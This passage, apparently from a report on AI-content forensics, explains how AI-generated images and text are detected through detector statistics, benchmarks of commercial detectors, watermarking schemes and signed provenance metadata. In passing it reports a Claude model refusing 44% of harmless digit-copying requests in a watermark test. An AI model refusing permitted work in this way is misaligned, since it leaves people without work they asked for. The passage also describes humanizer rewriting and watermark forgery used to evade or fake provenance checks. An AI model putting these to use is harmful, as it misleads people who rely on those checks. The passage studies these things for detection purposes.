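Models with a latent space allow a faster test. They include an autoencoder, in which an encoder $E$ compresses an image and a decoder $D$ turns the compressed version back into pixels. The examiner passes the image $x$ through both and measures the distance between $x$ and $D(E(x))$. An image that came from this decoder should return almost unchanged, while a photograph loses details that the compressed version cannot hold.

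A photograph of a clear sky also comes out of the autoencoder almost unchanged, because it has so little detail to lose. *DNA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles this by passing the image through the autoencoder twice and comparing the two errors, and it also corrects for how uniform the image is. A detailed photograph should lose a lot the first time and much less the second, since the first pass has already removed what the autoencoder cannot represent. An image generated by that autoencoder's decoder should lose little both times.

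This test identifies a family of models, because related models often share an autoencoder. To find the exact model within the family, DNA adds noise to the compressed image at several levels and checks which model predicts the clean version best. The researchers built a benchmark of 30,000 images with 24 candidate models in six families, plus real photographs and images from other generators. The full method reached 89.11% accuracy, 33.15% better than the strongest alternative.

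That result applies to naming a source, not to separating real pictures from generated ones. A picture that matches none of the six families could be a photograph or the output of a generator outside the list. The examiner also needs a working copy of each candidate model, which rules out most commercial systems unless their developer helps. An editing tool that passes a whole photograph through an autoencoder may leave the decoder's marks across the entire image, even if the edit changes only one corner.

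### Camera noise as evidence of a real photograph

No camera sensor is equally sensitive to light at every pixel, so each pixel records slightly too much or too little. A pixel that reads half a percent too bright does so in every picture, so the pattern of these errors marks one particular camera. Forensic examiners call this pattern photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU.

Examiners extract it in much the same way as a model fingerprint. Because the error is proportional to the light, they give bright areas more weight. With $R_i$ as the residual and $D_i$ as the denoised image, the estimate for each pixel is

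$$\hat{K} = \frac{\sum_i R_i D_i}{\sum_i D_i^2}$$

A match to a camera is useful evidence, but the examiner needs the camera or other pictures taken with it. An anonymous image from the internet usually comes with neither, and failing to match it to one camera does not rule out other cameras.

Modern phones make it harder to reliably match a picture to the phone that took it, because their software adds patterns of its own. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, 2025) describes diagonal patterns in pictures from Samsung phones. Two phones with the same software can share such a pattern, so a picture from one can appear to match the other. Using raw files, which contain the sensor data before most processing, prevented these false matches. The patterns can also show where a phone has artificially blurred the background of a portrait.

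Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tested whether the sensor's pattern survives this processing. They collected 1,200 pictures from 30 recent Google, Samsung and Apple phones, and compared only phones with the same software. For one version of Apple's software, keeping the false-positive rate at 5% required a threshold of 1,527 instead of the customary 60. At that threshold, the standard score identified the right iPhone in only 11.2% of pictures.

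They then took each picture's average score against the other phones in its group and subtracted it from the picture's score, which removes most of what the phones have in common. For the same iPhones, the true-positive rate rose to 93.8%. A match now multiplied the odds that this phone took the picture by about 19 (the likelihood ratio), compared with about 2 before. Other groups improved less, and one group of Samsung phones reached only 44%. The method is not ready for casework, because no group had more than six phones and it assumes that the right phone is among the candidates. The results do show that the software had hidden the sensor's pattern without erasing it.

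AI images can also match a camera that had nothing to do with them. Klier and Baier compared 150 generated pictures with the noise patterns of 22 phones, using the standard threshold of 60 for a match. All the ChatGPT pictures falsely matched every phone, and the false-positive rate for Firefly was 61%. They warn that someone could generate an illegal image to incriminate another person, and that the standard procedure might then trace it to that person's phone.

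The false matches depended on an unexplained anomaly in the corner of the generated images. When Klier and Baier kept only the central 512 by 512 pixels, the false-positive rate fell to zero, and AI images still clearly matched their own generators. Any laboratory could easily adopt this crop, but it discards about 98% of a 12-megapixel photograph, and with it much of the evidence for a true match. The phones in the study were several years old and the image set was small, so the exact rates may not apply to newer devices.

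Noise that looks like camera noise is not good evidence of a photograph either. In a real sensor, the amount of noise depends on the brightness of the scene. Klier and Baier found a correlation of about −0.5 between noise and brightness in both photographs and generated images. The generators presumably learned this relationship from photographs. Only a match to a specific sensor points to a camera, and even that needs the precautions above.

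Phone software can also cause the opposite mistake. One of the 11 models that Wang and colleagues counted as image generators in 2019 was a network that brightens photographs taken in the dark. Its pictures showed real scenes recorded by a camera, yet the ProGAN-trained classifier separated them from ordinary photographs with an average precision of 92.7%. A detector could therefore flag genuine night shots as AI-generated if the phone uses a similar network.

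## Statistical signs of AI text

Any sign that AI generated a text has to be in its words and punctuation. Language models tend to produce words that are probable in context, and their later training leads them to repeat certain phrasings and structures.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually with some randomness. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue that a model learns these probabilities from the writing of a huge number of people, so it imitates how people write collectively. An individual chooses words to express a particular meaning, and picks improbable ones more often than a model does.

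### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If a text has $L$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, and the model gives each a probability $p$ based on the tokens before it, then

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model gives the four words of "The sky was blue" probabilities of 0.2, 0.005, 0.5 and 0.2, their product is 0.0001, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0001, which is 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose each word from ten equally likely ones. If the sentence ended in "loud" instead, with a probability of 0.00002, the perplexity would be 100.

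The simplest detector flags any text with low perplexity. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) show in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* that this fails when the prompt is strange. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer's log perplexity was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so a perplexity test would have classified it as human. The prompt made "capybara" and "astrophysics" likely words for GPT-4, but a detector has to calculate perplexity without the prompt.

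### Comparing a text with its alternatives

One way around this problem is to ask whether a text is more probable than slightly different versions of itself. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, hide random two-word stretches of a passage until about 15% of it is missing, and have a second model fill the gaps. They repeat this 100 times. The model under suspicion then scores the original $x$ and the rewrites $\tilde{x}$:

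$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \operatorname{mean}\left[\log p(\tilde{x})\right]$$

A passage that the model wrote tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so most small changes lower its score and $d$ is large. Small changes to a human passage may raise or lower the score, so $d$ is closer to zero. The name "probability curvature" refers to the shape of the peak. On fake news articles from the model GPT-NeoX, the method reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier test of this kind.

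Scoring 100 rewrites of every passage is slow. Bao and colleagues keep the passage fixed and ask, at each position, what other tokens the model might have put there. A single run of the model gives the probabilities of all of them. The score is

$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

where $\tilde{\mu}$ and $\tilde{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability when the tokens are random draws from those alternatives. Machine text typically scored around 3 and human text around 0. A set of tests that took DetectGPT 22 hours took the new method about four minutes. It was also better at detecting text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, with an AUROC of 0.93 instead of 0.72, even though the researchers had to use other models to estimate the probabilities.

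Hans and colleagues compare two closely related models in their detector, Binoculars:

$$B(x) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}(x)}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}(x)}$$

The numerator measures how unlikely the text is under one model. The denominator, the cross-perplexity, measures how unlikely one model's predictions are under the other at the same points in the text, which gives a baseline for how unusual a machine's words would be there. The capybara passage scored 0.73, so its baseline was about 3.0. Its words were unusual, but less so than the baseline. Binoculars correctly classified the passage as machine text because its score was below the threshold of 0.901. On news, stories and student essays, Binoculars detected over 90% of the ChatGPT text with a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

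Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars did much worse in a recent test. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of language models rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Both methods missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version. This is partly because a rewritten abstract keeps much of the human author's content and terminology, but rewriting is also a very common way to use AI.

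### Habits of style, and classifiers that learn them

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to give the kind of answers people want, which also gives it a style. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked several models to name the source of AI-written stories, news articles and opinion pieces and to explain their answers. According to the explanations, OpenAI's GPT models hedge their claims and often use aphorisms, Anthropic's Claude treats opposing views charitably and ends its stories quietly, and Google's Gemini piles up adjectives and invents named sources for its news articles.

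These habits work much like a model fingerprint. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but for only 35% of texts from eight other developers. It attributed nearly every text by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training its models on Claude's output, and Desai and colleagues consider the mistake consistent with that accusation. A style can therefore pass from one model to another through training data, as compression marks can pass from photographs to an image generator.

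A trained classifier learns to recognize AI text from labelled examples. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how their company built one of the leading commercial detectors. They began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For each document they selected, they had a language model write a "mirror", an AI document on the same topic and of similar length. For a restaurant review, the prompt might ask for a review of the same restaurant with the same star rating and word count, as *DAMAGE* (2025) describes. Without this matching, the classifier might learn differences in subject or length, just as some image detectors learned to recognize compression.

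Most pairs were too easy for the classifier to learn much from. Emi and Spero therefore ran the partly trained classifier on the rest of the human documents, made mirrors of those it wrongly flagged as AI, and trained it again on the flagged documents and their mirrors. This method, called hard negative mining, concentrates the training on human writing that looks most like AI writing, which should reduce false positives.

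The classifier still does better on types of text it has trained on. A version that had never trained on email wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails, a large archive of company correspondence, as AI-generated. After training on other emails from the archive, it made no errors on 1,000 that Emi and Spero had held back.

### Jabarian and Imas's test of four detectors

Companies that sell detectors benefit from good results, so independent tests are valuable. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and a free one based on the language model RoBERTa. The two economists, who declared no financial ties related to the study, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews.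 GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each generated a matching set.

The table shows the results by genre, from shortest to longest. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the highest false-negative rate (the share of AI passages missed) among the four models.

| Genre (mean words in human passages) | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
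| Amazon reviews (80) | 0.5%, 0.5% | 2.4%, 5.0% | 1.7%, 1.6% | 30.6%, 51.0% |
| Restaurant reviews (133) | 0.8%, 2.0% | 1.0%, 7.0% | 2.2%, 4.5% | 51.8%, 33.0% |
| Blog posts (199) | 0%, 1.0% | 0.5%, 4.5% | 0%, 2.1% | 64.9%, 29.0% |
| News articles (460) | 0.1%, 0.3% | 1.0%, 1.7% | 0.3%, 1.0% | 77.8%, 14.3% |
| Résumés (790) | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0.1%, 0% | 69.1%, 12.5% |
| Novel excerpts (967) | 0%, 0% | 0.5%, 3.2% | 0.3%, 0.6% | 53.2%, 22.3% |

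The commercial detectors were generally more accurate on longer passages. RoBERTa, which its developers had trained on text from the 2019 model GPT-2, was useless and often rated human passages as more likely to be AI-generated than actual AI passages.

These figures overstate the detectors' accuracy in ordinary use, because Jabarian and Imas chose a separate threshold for each genre to maximize the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates, using the same passages they tested on. With a single threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. But Originality.ai then missed 37.3% of the passages from Claude Opus 4. It ranked AI novels above human ones almost perfectly but gave many of the AI novels low scores, so its best threshold for novels was about 0.003, which an ordinary user would not know.

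Jabarian and Imas propose a policy cap to deal with this. An institution decides the highest false-positive rate it will accept, then sets each detector's threshold to stay within it. Jabarian and Imas treat 0.5%, or one false accusation per 200 human texts, as a strict cap. The table gives the share of AI passages missed with a threshold of 0.5, then with the 0.5% cap.

| Model that wrote the text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
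|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3%, 0.1% | 0.3%, 100% | 16.1%, 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.2%, 0.4% | 2.9%, 100% | 37.3%, 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.5%, 0.1% | 0.9%, 100% | 18.8%, 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.7%, 0.4% | 1.5%, 100% | 2.7%, 0.8% |

Only Pangram met the cap on false positives and still caught nearly all the AI text. GPTZero missed 100% of the AI text under that cap, mostly because its scores are coarse. It wrongly flagged about 14 human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and the cap allowed only nine. Apparently, any threshold that brought the number down to nine or fewer also made GPTZero miss all the AI text. With a cap of 1%, it missed at most 2.9%.

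About 8% of the passages had fewer than 50 words. On these, Pangram's false-positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews. Pangram also missed 22% of the short news items from Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed 44%, but the percentages imply only nine such items, so both rates are unreliable. GPTZero missed 20% of Gemini's short restaurant reviews, a somewhat larger group. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short texts.

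Jabarian and Imas also ran every AI passage through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" program that rewrites AI text to evade detection. Depending on genre and model, Pangram then missed 0% to 5% of passages, Originality.ai 2% to 21%, and GPTZero 26% to 77%. The rewriting damaged some texts. For example, it added a "recent court loss" to an article about a failed bill in North Dakota's senate.

The corpus probably made detection too easy. Half the human passages came from novels on Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, so a detector could partly rely on the difference between old and modern English. One of the published short AI passages is a refusal by Claude Sonnet 4 to write a joke about people with dwarfism, which any reader would recognize as AI. The prompts were plain requests for a passage on a topic, with no instruction to imitate a particular writer.

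### Newer models and harder tests

In June 2026, the research organization Epoch AI tested whether AI text is harder to detect when it imitates a real author. It gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The models also wrote on the same topics from a basic prompt. The detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai each missed 1% or less of the 297 basic passages, but they missed 10%, 11% and 18% of the unedited imitations, respectively. Scientific imitations were the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33.

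Pangram has advertised 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). Epoch AI's results are consistent with accuracy that high for text from its basic prompts, but not for its imitations.

Detectors can also miss text from new models. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors on rewritten abstracts, setting the false-positive rate at 1%. Detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. Those trained only on a company's earlier versions still worked for most new ones, but they caught just 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a new model from Meta. Of all the versions, these two differed most in vocabulary from the closest earlier model from the same company.

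The detectors for all 23 versions, combined so that a flag from any one counted, caught nearly all the AI text. They also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own false positives. A single detector trained on all the versions together flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Pangram flagged just one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of those rewrites.

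General-purpose models have also become good at detecting AI text. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. Desai and colleagues then gave a similar task to current models, using 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, the same as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, while Pangram flagged none. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram, so any bias would probably favour Pangram over Gemini. These models also quote the passages behind their verdicts, so readers can check the reasoning, which they can't do with only a score.

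### Mixed drafts

Many texts are partly human and partly AI. Desai and colleagues separate a document's ideas, meaning what it says and in what order, from its prose. A student might have a model polish an essay, or take a model's outline and write every sentence themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized AI prose 96.5% of the time when the ideas also came from AI, but 81.2% when they came from a person. Some of the misses in the second group are debatable, because the researchers counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose. In the most lightly edited versions from one collection, the model had typically changed only 2% of the words.

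AI ideas can also be hard to detect when people write them up in their own words. In such cases, Fable 5.2 classified the ideas as AI-generated 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time.

The lightly edited texts come from *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (2026), which turned human documents into AI ones through a series of revisions. The intermediate versions were often harder to classify than the untouched human text or the heavily AI-edited text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study of 6,500 texts in which AI text became harder to detect after human experts edited it, but editing by a model did not make it look human.

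Finding which sentences are AI-written is harder still. Another study cited in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* examined 1,445 jointly written texts. In almost half of them, authorship switched every three sentences or fewer on average, which leaves very little text for each judgment.

Some detectors offer a "mixed" label, but it needs caution. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates when only an "AI" verdict counted. Also counting GPTZero's "mixed" verdicts, including lower-confidence ones, raised its rate about tenfold. The newer EditLens estimates how heavily AI has edited a text, and *MixDetect* (2026) tries to do so for individual words. Such estimates suit many rules better than a yes-or-no verdict, since a journal may allow AI to correct grammar but not to write the argument. In peer review, however, rules that allow AI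 only for polishing cannot yet be enforced, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026).

### Experienced readers

People can learn to recognize AI text through practice, much as gemologists learn to recognize inclusions. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that frequent users of language models were very good at identifying AI text without any special training. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong about only one of 300 articles, which beat most of the automatic detectors in the study, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or humanized. The readers relied heavily on particular words, but also noticed subtler features that are hard for software to assess.

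The result is for a panel of five, and a single reader would probably make more mistakes. Most people also lack this experience. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes research in which ordinary readers were poor at identifying AI text but largely agreed with one another, and shared mistaken ideas about what human writing looks like. Agreement among readers is therefore good evidence only if those readers have proved accurate on texts of known origin.

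### Short, formulaic and much-reprinted texts

Short texts are hard to classify because each word is weak evidence. Perplexity is calculated from the average surprise of the words in a text. If the surprises of different words are roughly independent, the random error in that average shrinks with the square root of the text's length. The error for a 50-word review is then more than four times the error for a 1,000-word chapter. Trained classifiers don't have to compute perplexity, but a short text also contains fewer of the habits they detect.

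Formulaic writing is predictable whether a person or an AI produces it. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) argues that academic prose by second-language writers relies on recurring features that make it look like AI text to detectors. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of 91 such essays, so this bias is not inevitable. But a detector that avoids false positives on conventional prose may miss more AI text that follows the same conventions, which could partly explain why scientific imitations were so hard to detect.

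Statistical detectors can mistake widely reprinted human texts for machine writing. The US Constitution appears many times in training data, so a model can predict it almost word for word, and the text's perplexity is very low. Binoculars gave it a score of 0.76, well within the machine range, and classified three of 11 famous texts as machine-written. It scored random strings of tokens, which no person would write, as human because a language model would almost never produce them. Binoculars measures whether a similar model would be likely to produce a text, so an old printed copy of the Constitution is much better evidence of who wrote it than its score.

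## Marks added on purpose and records of origin

In 1983 the maker of Ramaura synthetic rubies reportedly added a few parts per million of a rare-earth element to the flux so that the stones would glow orange-yellow under ultraviolet light and be easy to recognize. Kane (1983), in *The Ramaura Synthetic Ruby*, examined 82 uncut crystals and 160 cut stones. Most of the crystal clusters and the flat crystals suited to cutting had strongly glowing yellow or orange zones, but most of the cut stones did not.

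The glowing zones were thin and ran parallel to the crystal's outer faces, so cutting removed most of them, just as it removes the colourless outer layer of Douros rubies. Kane thought most of the additive had entered the crystals late in their growth. This is probably because rare-earth atoms are much larger than the aluminium atoms they replace, so the crystal takes in few of them and the rest build up in the flux. Some cut stones still had a small chalky yellow patch near the rim or the pointed base, which Kane considered a good sign of synthetic origin, but a stone without a patch could be natural or synthetic.

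Two sensitive methods of chemical analysis found no sign of the additive. The maker kept the additive's identity secret, though it may have been lanthanum, the rare-earth element in the Tokyo ruby. The additive may even have made another test, ultraviolet absorption, less useful. When a Swiss laboratory tested seven Ramaura stones this way, the five reportedly doped ones fell in or near the range of natural rubies, while the two undoped ones fell in or near the synthetic range. Seven stones are too few to show that the additive caused the difference. In 1996 Kuehn and Read still thought the glow might prove to be the main way to identify Ramaura rubies, but they also noted that some cut stones lacked it.

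### Inscriptions on diamonds

Diamond companies mark stones after cutting. A laser can write a few characters, legible only with a loupe, on the girdle, the narrow rim around a cut diamond. In 1999 General Electric began treating brownish diamonds with heat and high pressure to remove their colour. Gem laboratories could not yet reliably detect this treatment, so Pegasus Overseas, the company that sold the stones, inscribed them "GE POL". Polishing off an inscription takes very little weight off the stone, and GIA soon received GE POL diamonds from which someone had removed some or all of the letters. Laboratories later learned to identify the treatment by using spectroscopy to detect changes in the crystal's atomic defects, which polishing does not erase.

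Forgers also add inscriptions. Laboratories often inscribe a diamond with the number of the report they keep on it. GIA has received laboratory-grown diamonds inscribed with the report numbers of similar natural ones. A buyer can use the number to look up the report, but someone still has to check that the report describes this stone. That check may need a microscope, as with the synthetic sapphire that matched a natural stone's GIA report.

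### How a text watermark works

Anyone who can read an inscription can also see what to polish off or copy. AI watermarks make this harder by tying the mark to a secret key. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a simple version for text. Each time the model is about to choose a token, the software takes these steps:

1. It combines the previous token with the key to produce a number that looks random.
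2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a fraction $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a "red" list.
3. It raises the probabilities of the green tokens.
4. It picks a token from the adjusted probabilities.

If $p_k$ is the original probability of a green token, and $P_G$ is the total probability of all green tokens, the adjusted probability is

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{e^{\delta} p_k}{e^{\delta} P_G + (1 - P_G)}$$

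where $\delta$ sets the strength of the watermark. With $\delta = 2$, the factor $e^{\delta}$ is about 7.4. If two words are equally good and only one is green, the model now picks the green one 88% of the time. But if it is 99% sure of a red word, such as "Obama" after "Barack", it still picks that word at least 93% of the time. The watermark therefore has most of its effect where the choice of word matters least.

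A detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the lists, counts the green tokens $G$ among the $T$ tokens of the text, and compares the count with what chance would produce:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give an example with 36 tokens and $\gamma = 0.25$. A person who knew nothing about the lists would use about nine green tokens, but the watermarked text had 28. The score is $(28 - 9)/\sqrt{6.75}$, or about 7.3. They put the probability of this happening by chance at about $6 \times 10^{-14}$, but that figure relies on an approximation that is poor for counts this extreme. The exact binomial probability is about $5 \times 10^{-11}$, or one in 20 billion, which is still negligible.

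They suggest flagging a text when $z$ exceeds 4, which should wrongly flag about one human text in 30,000. In a test on 200-token passages with half the vocabulary green, the watermarked model used an average of 159.5 green tokens, well above the threshold of about 128. The detector caught 98.4% of the passages. It mostly missed predictable ones, such as text the model had recited from memory. Repetition can cause false positives, because a phrase whose second word happens to be green adds to the count every time it appears. Counting each pair of tokens only once prevents this.

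### Watermarks in Gemini and Claude

Favouring green tokens slightly changes what the model writes. With equal lists and $\delta = 2$, a word that the model would have chosen 99% of the time is chosen about 98% of the time on average. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which avoids this change and which Google uses for its Gemini models. The key and the last four tokens determine a series of scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. The model draws a group of candidates from its usual probabilities, and they compete in pairs until one token remains. Each round uses the next function in the series, and the higher-scoring token in each pair advances, with ties settled at random.

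Suppose there is only one round, and the model considers "overcast" and "grey" equally likely. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, "grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so it wins 75% of the time. After different preceding words the scores may be the other way round, so each word still appears half the time overall. Averaged over all the possible scores, however, the winner has a score of 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% in ordinary text. A detector with the key averages the scores over all $T$ tokens and $m$ rounds:

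$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$$

Here $g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$ is the score that function $\ell$ gives to token $x_t$, and $r_t$ is the number that the key and the preceding tokens produce. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Later rounds add less evidence because each round leaves less randomness in the choice of token. Dathathri and colleagues also compared user ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality from the watermark.

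Claude's text watermark is a version of the same method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The company introduced it in August 2026 to comply with EU law and has since added it to many older models. On six of those models, the mark may be unreliable if a user changes the settings that control randomness (Anthropic, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*).

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the concern that a company could put an AI mark on its own press release by having Claude clean up or translate it. The concern is justified for translation, because Claude chooses every word. A light proofread changes few words, so it may add too little of the watermark to detect. In both cases the ideas come from a person, and the watermark is evidence only about the wording. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't distinguish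 text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

### Checking for a watermark without the key

Anyone with an ultraviolet lamp could look for the glow in a Ramaura ruby, but reading Claude's watermark requires Anthropic's key. The company's detector is in private preview for organizations such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and for some business customers. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to confirm from the outside that Claude Fable 5.1 has the watermark Anthropic describes.

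The attempt relied on the same preceding tokens always pushing the next choice in the same direction. Desyatirikov had the model copy a sentence containing a string of digits and then choose one of four words, and checked whether the choice changed with the digits. Ten versions of this test found no watermark. An experiment on a small open model suggested a possible reason. SynthID-Text does not mark a choice when the same preceding tokens have already come up. If the software also counts tokens in the user's prompt, copying the digits turns the watermark off for the word choice being tested.

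Desyatirikov then had Claude write out long numbers from digits that the prompt had separated with spaces. The probability of Fable's preferred word now varied by 0.57 depending on the final digit, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some digits more than others, which broke a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model with no watermark also showed a shift of 0.59. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic added the watermark to the other two Claude models and one of them developed the same pattern with no refusals. A watermark is now the most likely explanation. But the main test alone took about 13,000 responses and was inconclusive, so outsiders mostly have to rely on developers' descriptions of what their watermarks do.

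### How image watermarks work

An image has far more room for a hidden signal than a text does. Suppose that a key assigns $k_i = +1$ or $-1$ to each of a million pixels, and that software makes each pixel one brightness level lighter or darker to match. The detector filters out the scene, which leaves a residual $r_i$ at each pixel, and computes

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i r_i$$

In an unmarked image, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel and $S$ is near 0, while in a marked image $S$ is close to 1 if the filter leaves the mark intact. If the residuals typically vary by 10 levels, chance moves $S$ by only about $10/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.01$, so the mark is clearly detectable even though no viewer could see it. This simple scheme is vulnerable to cropping and resizing, which move the pixels out of alignment with the key.

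Newer systems learn a signal that tolerates such changes. Developers usually train two neural networks together, an encoder that marks the image and a decoder that learns to find the mark after compression, cropping and similar edits. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version, which had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. Its encoder works on the finished picture, so Google can use it with any generator. The mark can also hold a short message, such as one identifying the model that made the picture. A longer message or a tougher mark generally requires a more visible change.

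Another approach puts the mark in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. The developer uses a key to give that noise a pattern, such as a set of rings in its frequencies, and the model turns the noise into a picture as usual. To check a picture, the detector runs the process approximately in reverse, estimates the starting noise and looks for the pattern. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that marks added during generation are more robust than marks added afterwards. That may be true, but the paper counts SynthID among the marks added during generation, whereas Gowal and colleagues, who built SynthID, add its mark afterwards.

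The difference matters most for models that people can download, since a user can skip a separate marking step. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, train the mark into the part of the model that produces the pixels. They give each licensed copy its own code, which they could read back from its images with over 99.5% accuracy.

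### Forged and misleading watermarks

Cao and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to fake an image's origin by copying a watermark onto it from another image. This could discredit a genuine photograph or make a company seem responsible for a harmful picture that its model never produced. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, made authentic photographs test as AI-generated under one scheme. Against three others, forgery failed unless the attacker had the detector's exact encoder. They also note that photographers could mark their own pictures as AI-generated so that AI companies leave them out of training data.

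A secret key does not prevent the easiest deception. Someone who wants to cast doubt on a real photograph can have an AI tool make a trivial edit and then circulate the result, which carries a genuine watermark. Ro Khanna seems to have done this to himself by accident.

Companies can share a watermarking method without sharing a detector. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on transparency tools. OpenAI has used Google's SynthID for images since May 2026 and for audio since July. Its public detection tool, which now also accepts PDFs, still checks only for signals from OpenAI's own products. A fact-checker who doesn't know where a picture came from may therefore have to check with one company after another.

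### Signed metadata

A signed record can give more detail than a watermark, which holds little information. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include AI developers and camera makers. Software that follows the standard writes a record of how a file came about, computes a hash (a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the content), and signs both with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check the signature, recompute the hash to see whether the content has changed, and check whether the signer is on a list of trusted issuers.

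OpenAI publishes a sample result for developers in which an image's record lists the company as issuer, the model, and the time of generation to the second. The standard also has separate terms for a picture that AI created and one that AI helped to edit, so a full record could have settled the argument over Khanna's photograph. Some issuers' credentials are less specific, such as those Claude attaches to image files, which mean only that Claude made or processed the file.

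A valid signature proves that the holder of the key vouched for the record and that nobody has changed the file since. Whether the record is true depends on the signer's honesty and the security of its equipment. A gem report has the same limitation, since a buyer relies on the laboratory's competence as well as the document's authenticity.

Unlike a watermark, the record is separate from the picture, so it is easy to lose. Uploading a file to a platform or converting it to another format can remove the record, often unintentionally, and the file then looks like one that never had a record. OpenAI's watermark is a backup for such cases, but it can fail too. In the sample result, the tool found a trusted record but no watermark.

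A watermark can also lead back to a lost record. If it contains an identification number, software can use the number to find a copy of the record in a database, much as a jeweller uses the number on a diamond's girdle to find its report. The picture must then be checked against the record, because a forger who can copy the watermark can attach someone else's record to a new picture.

### Records of natural origin

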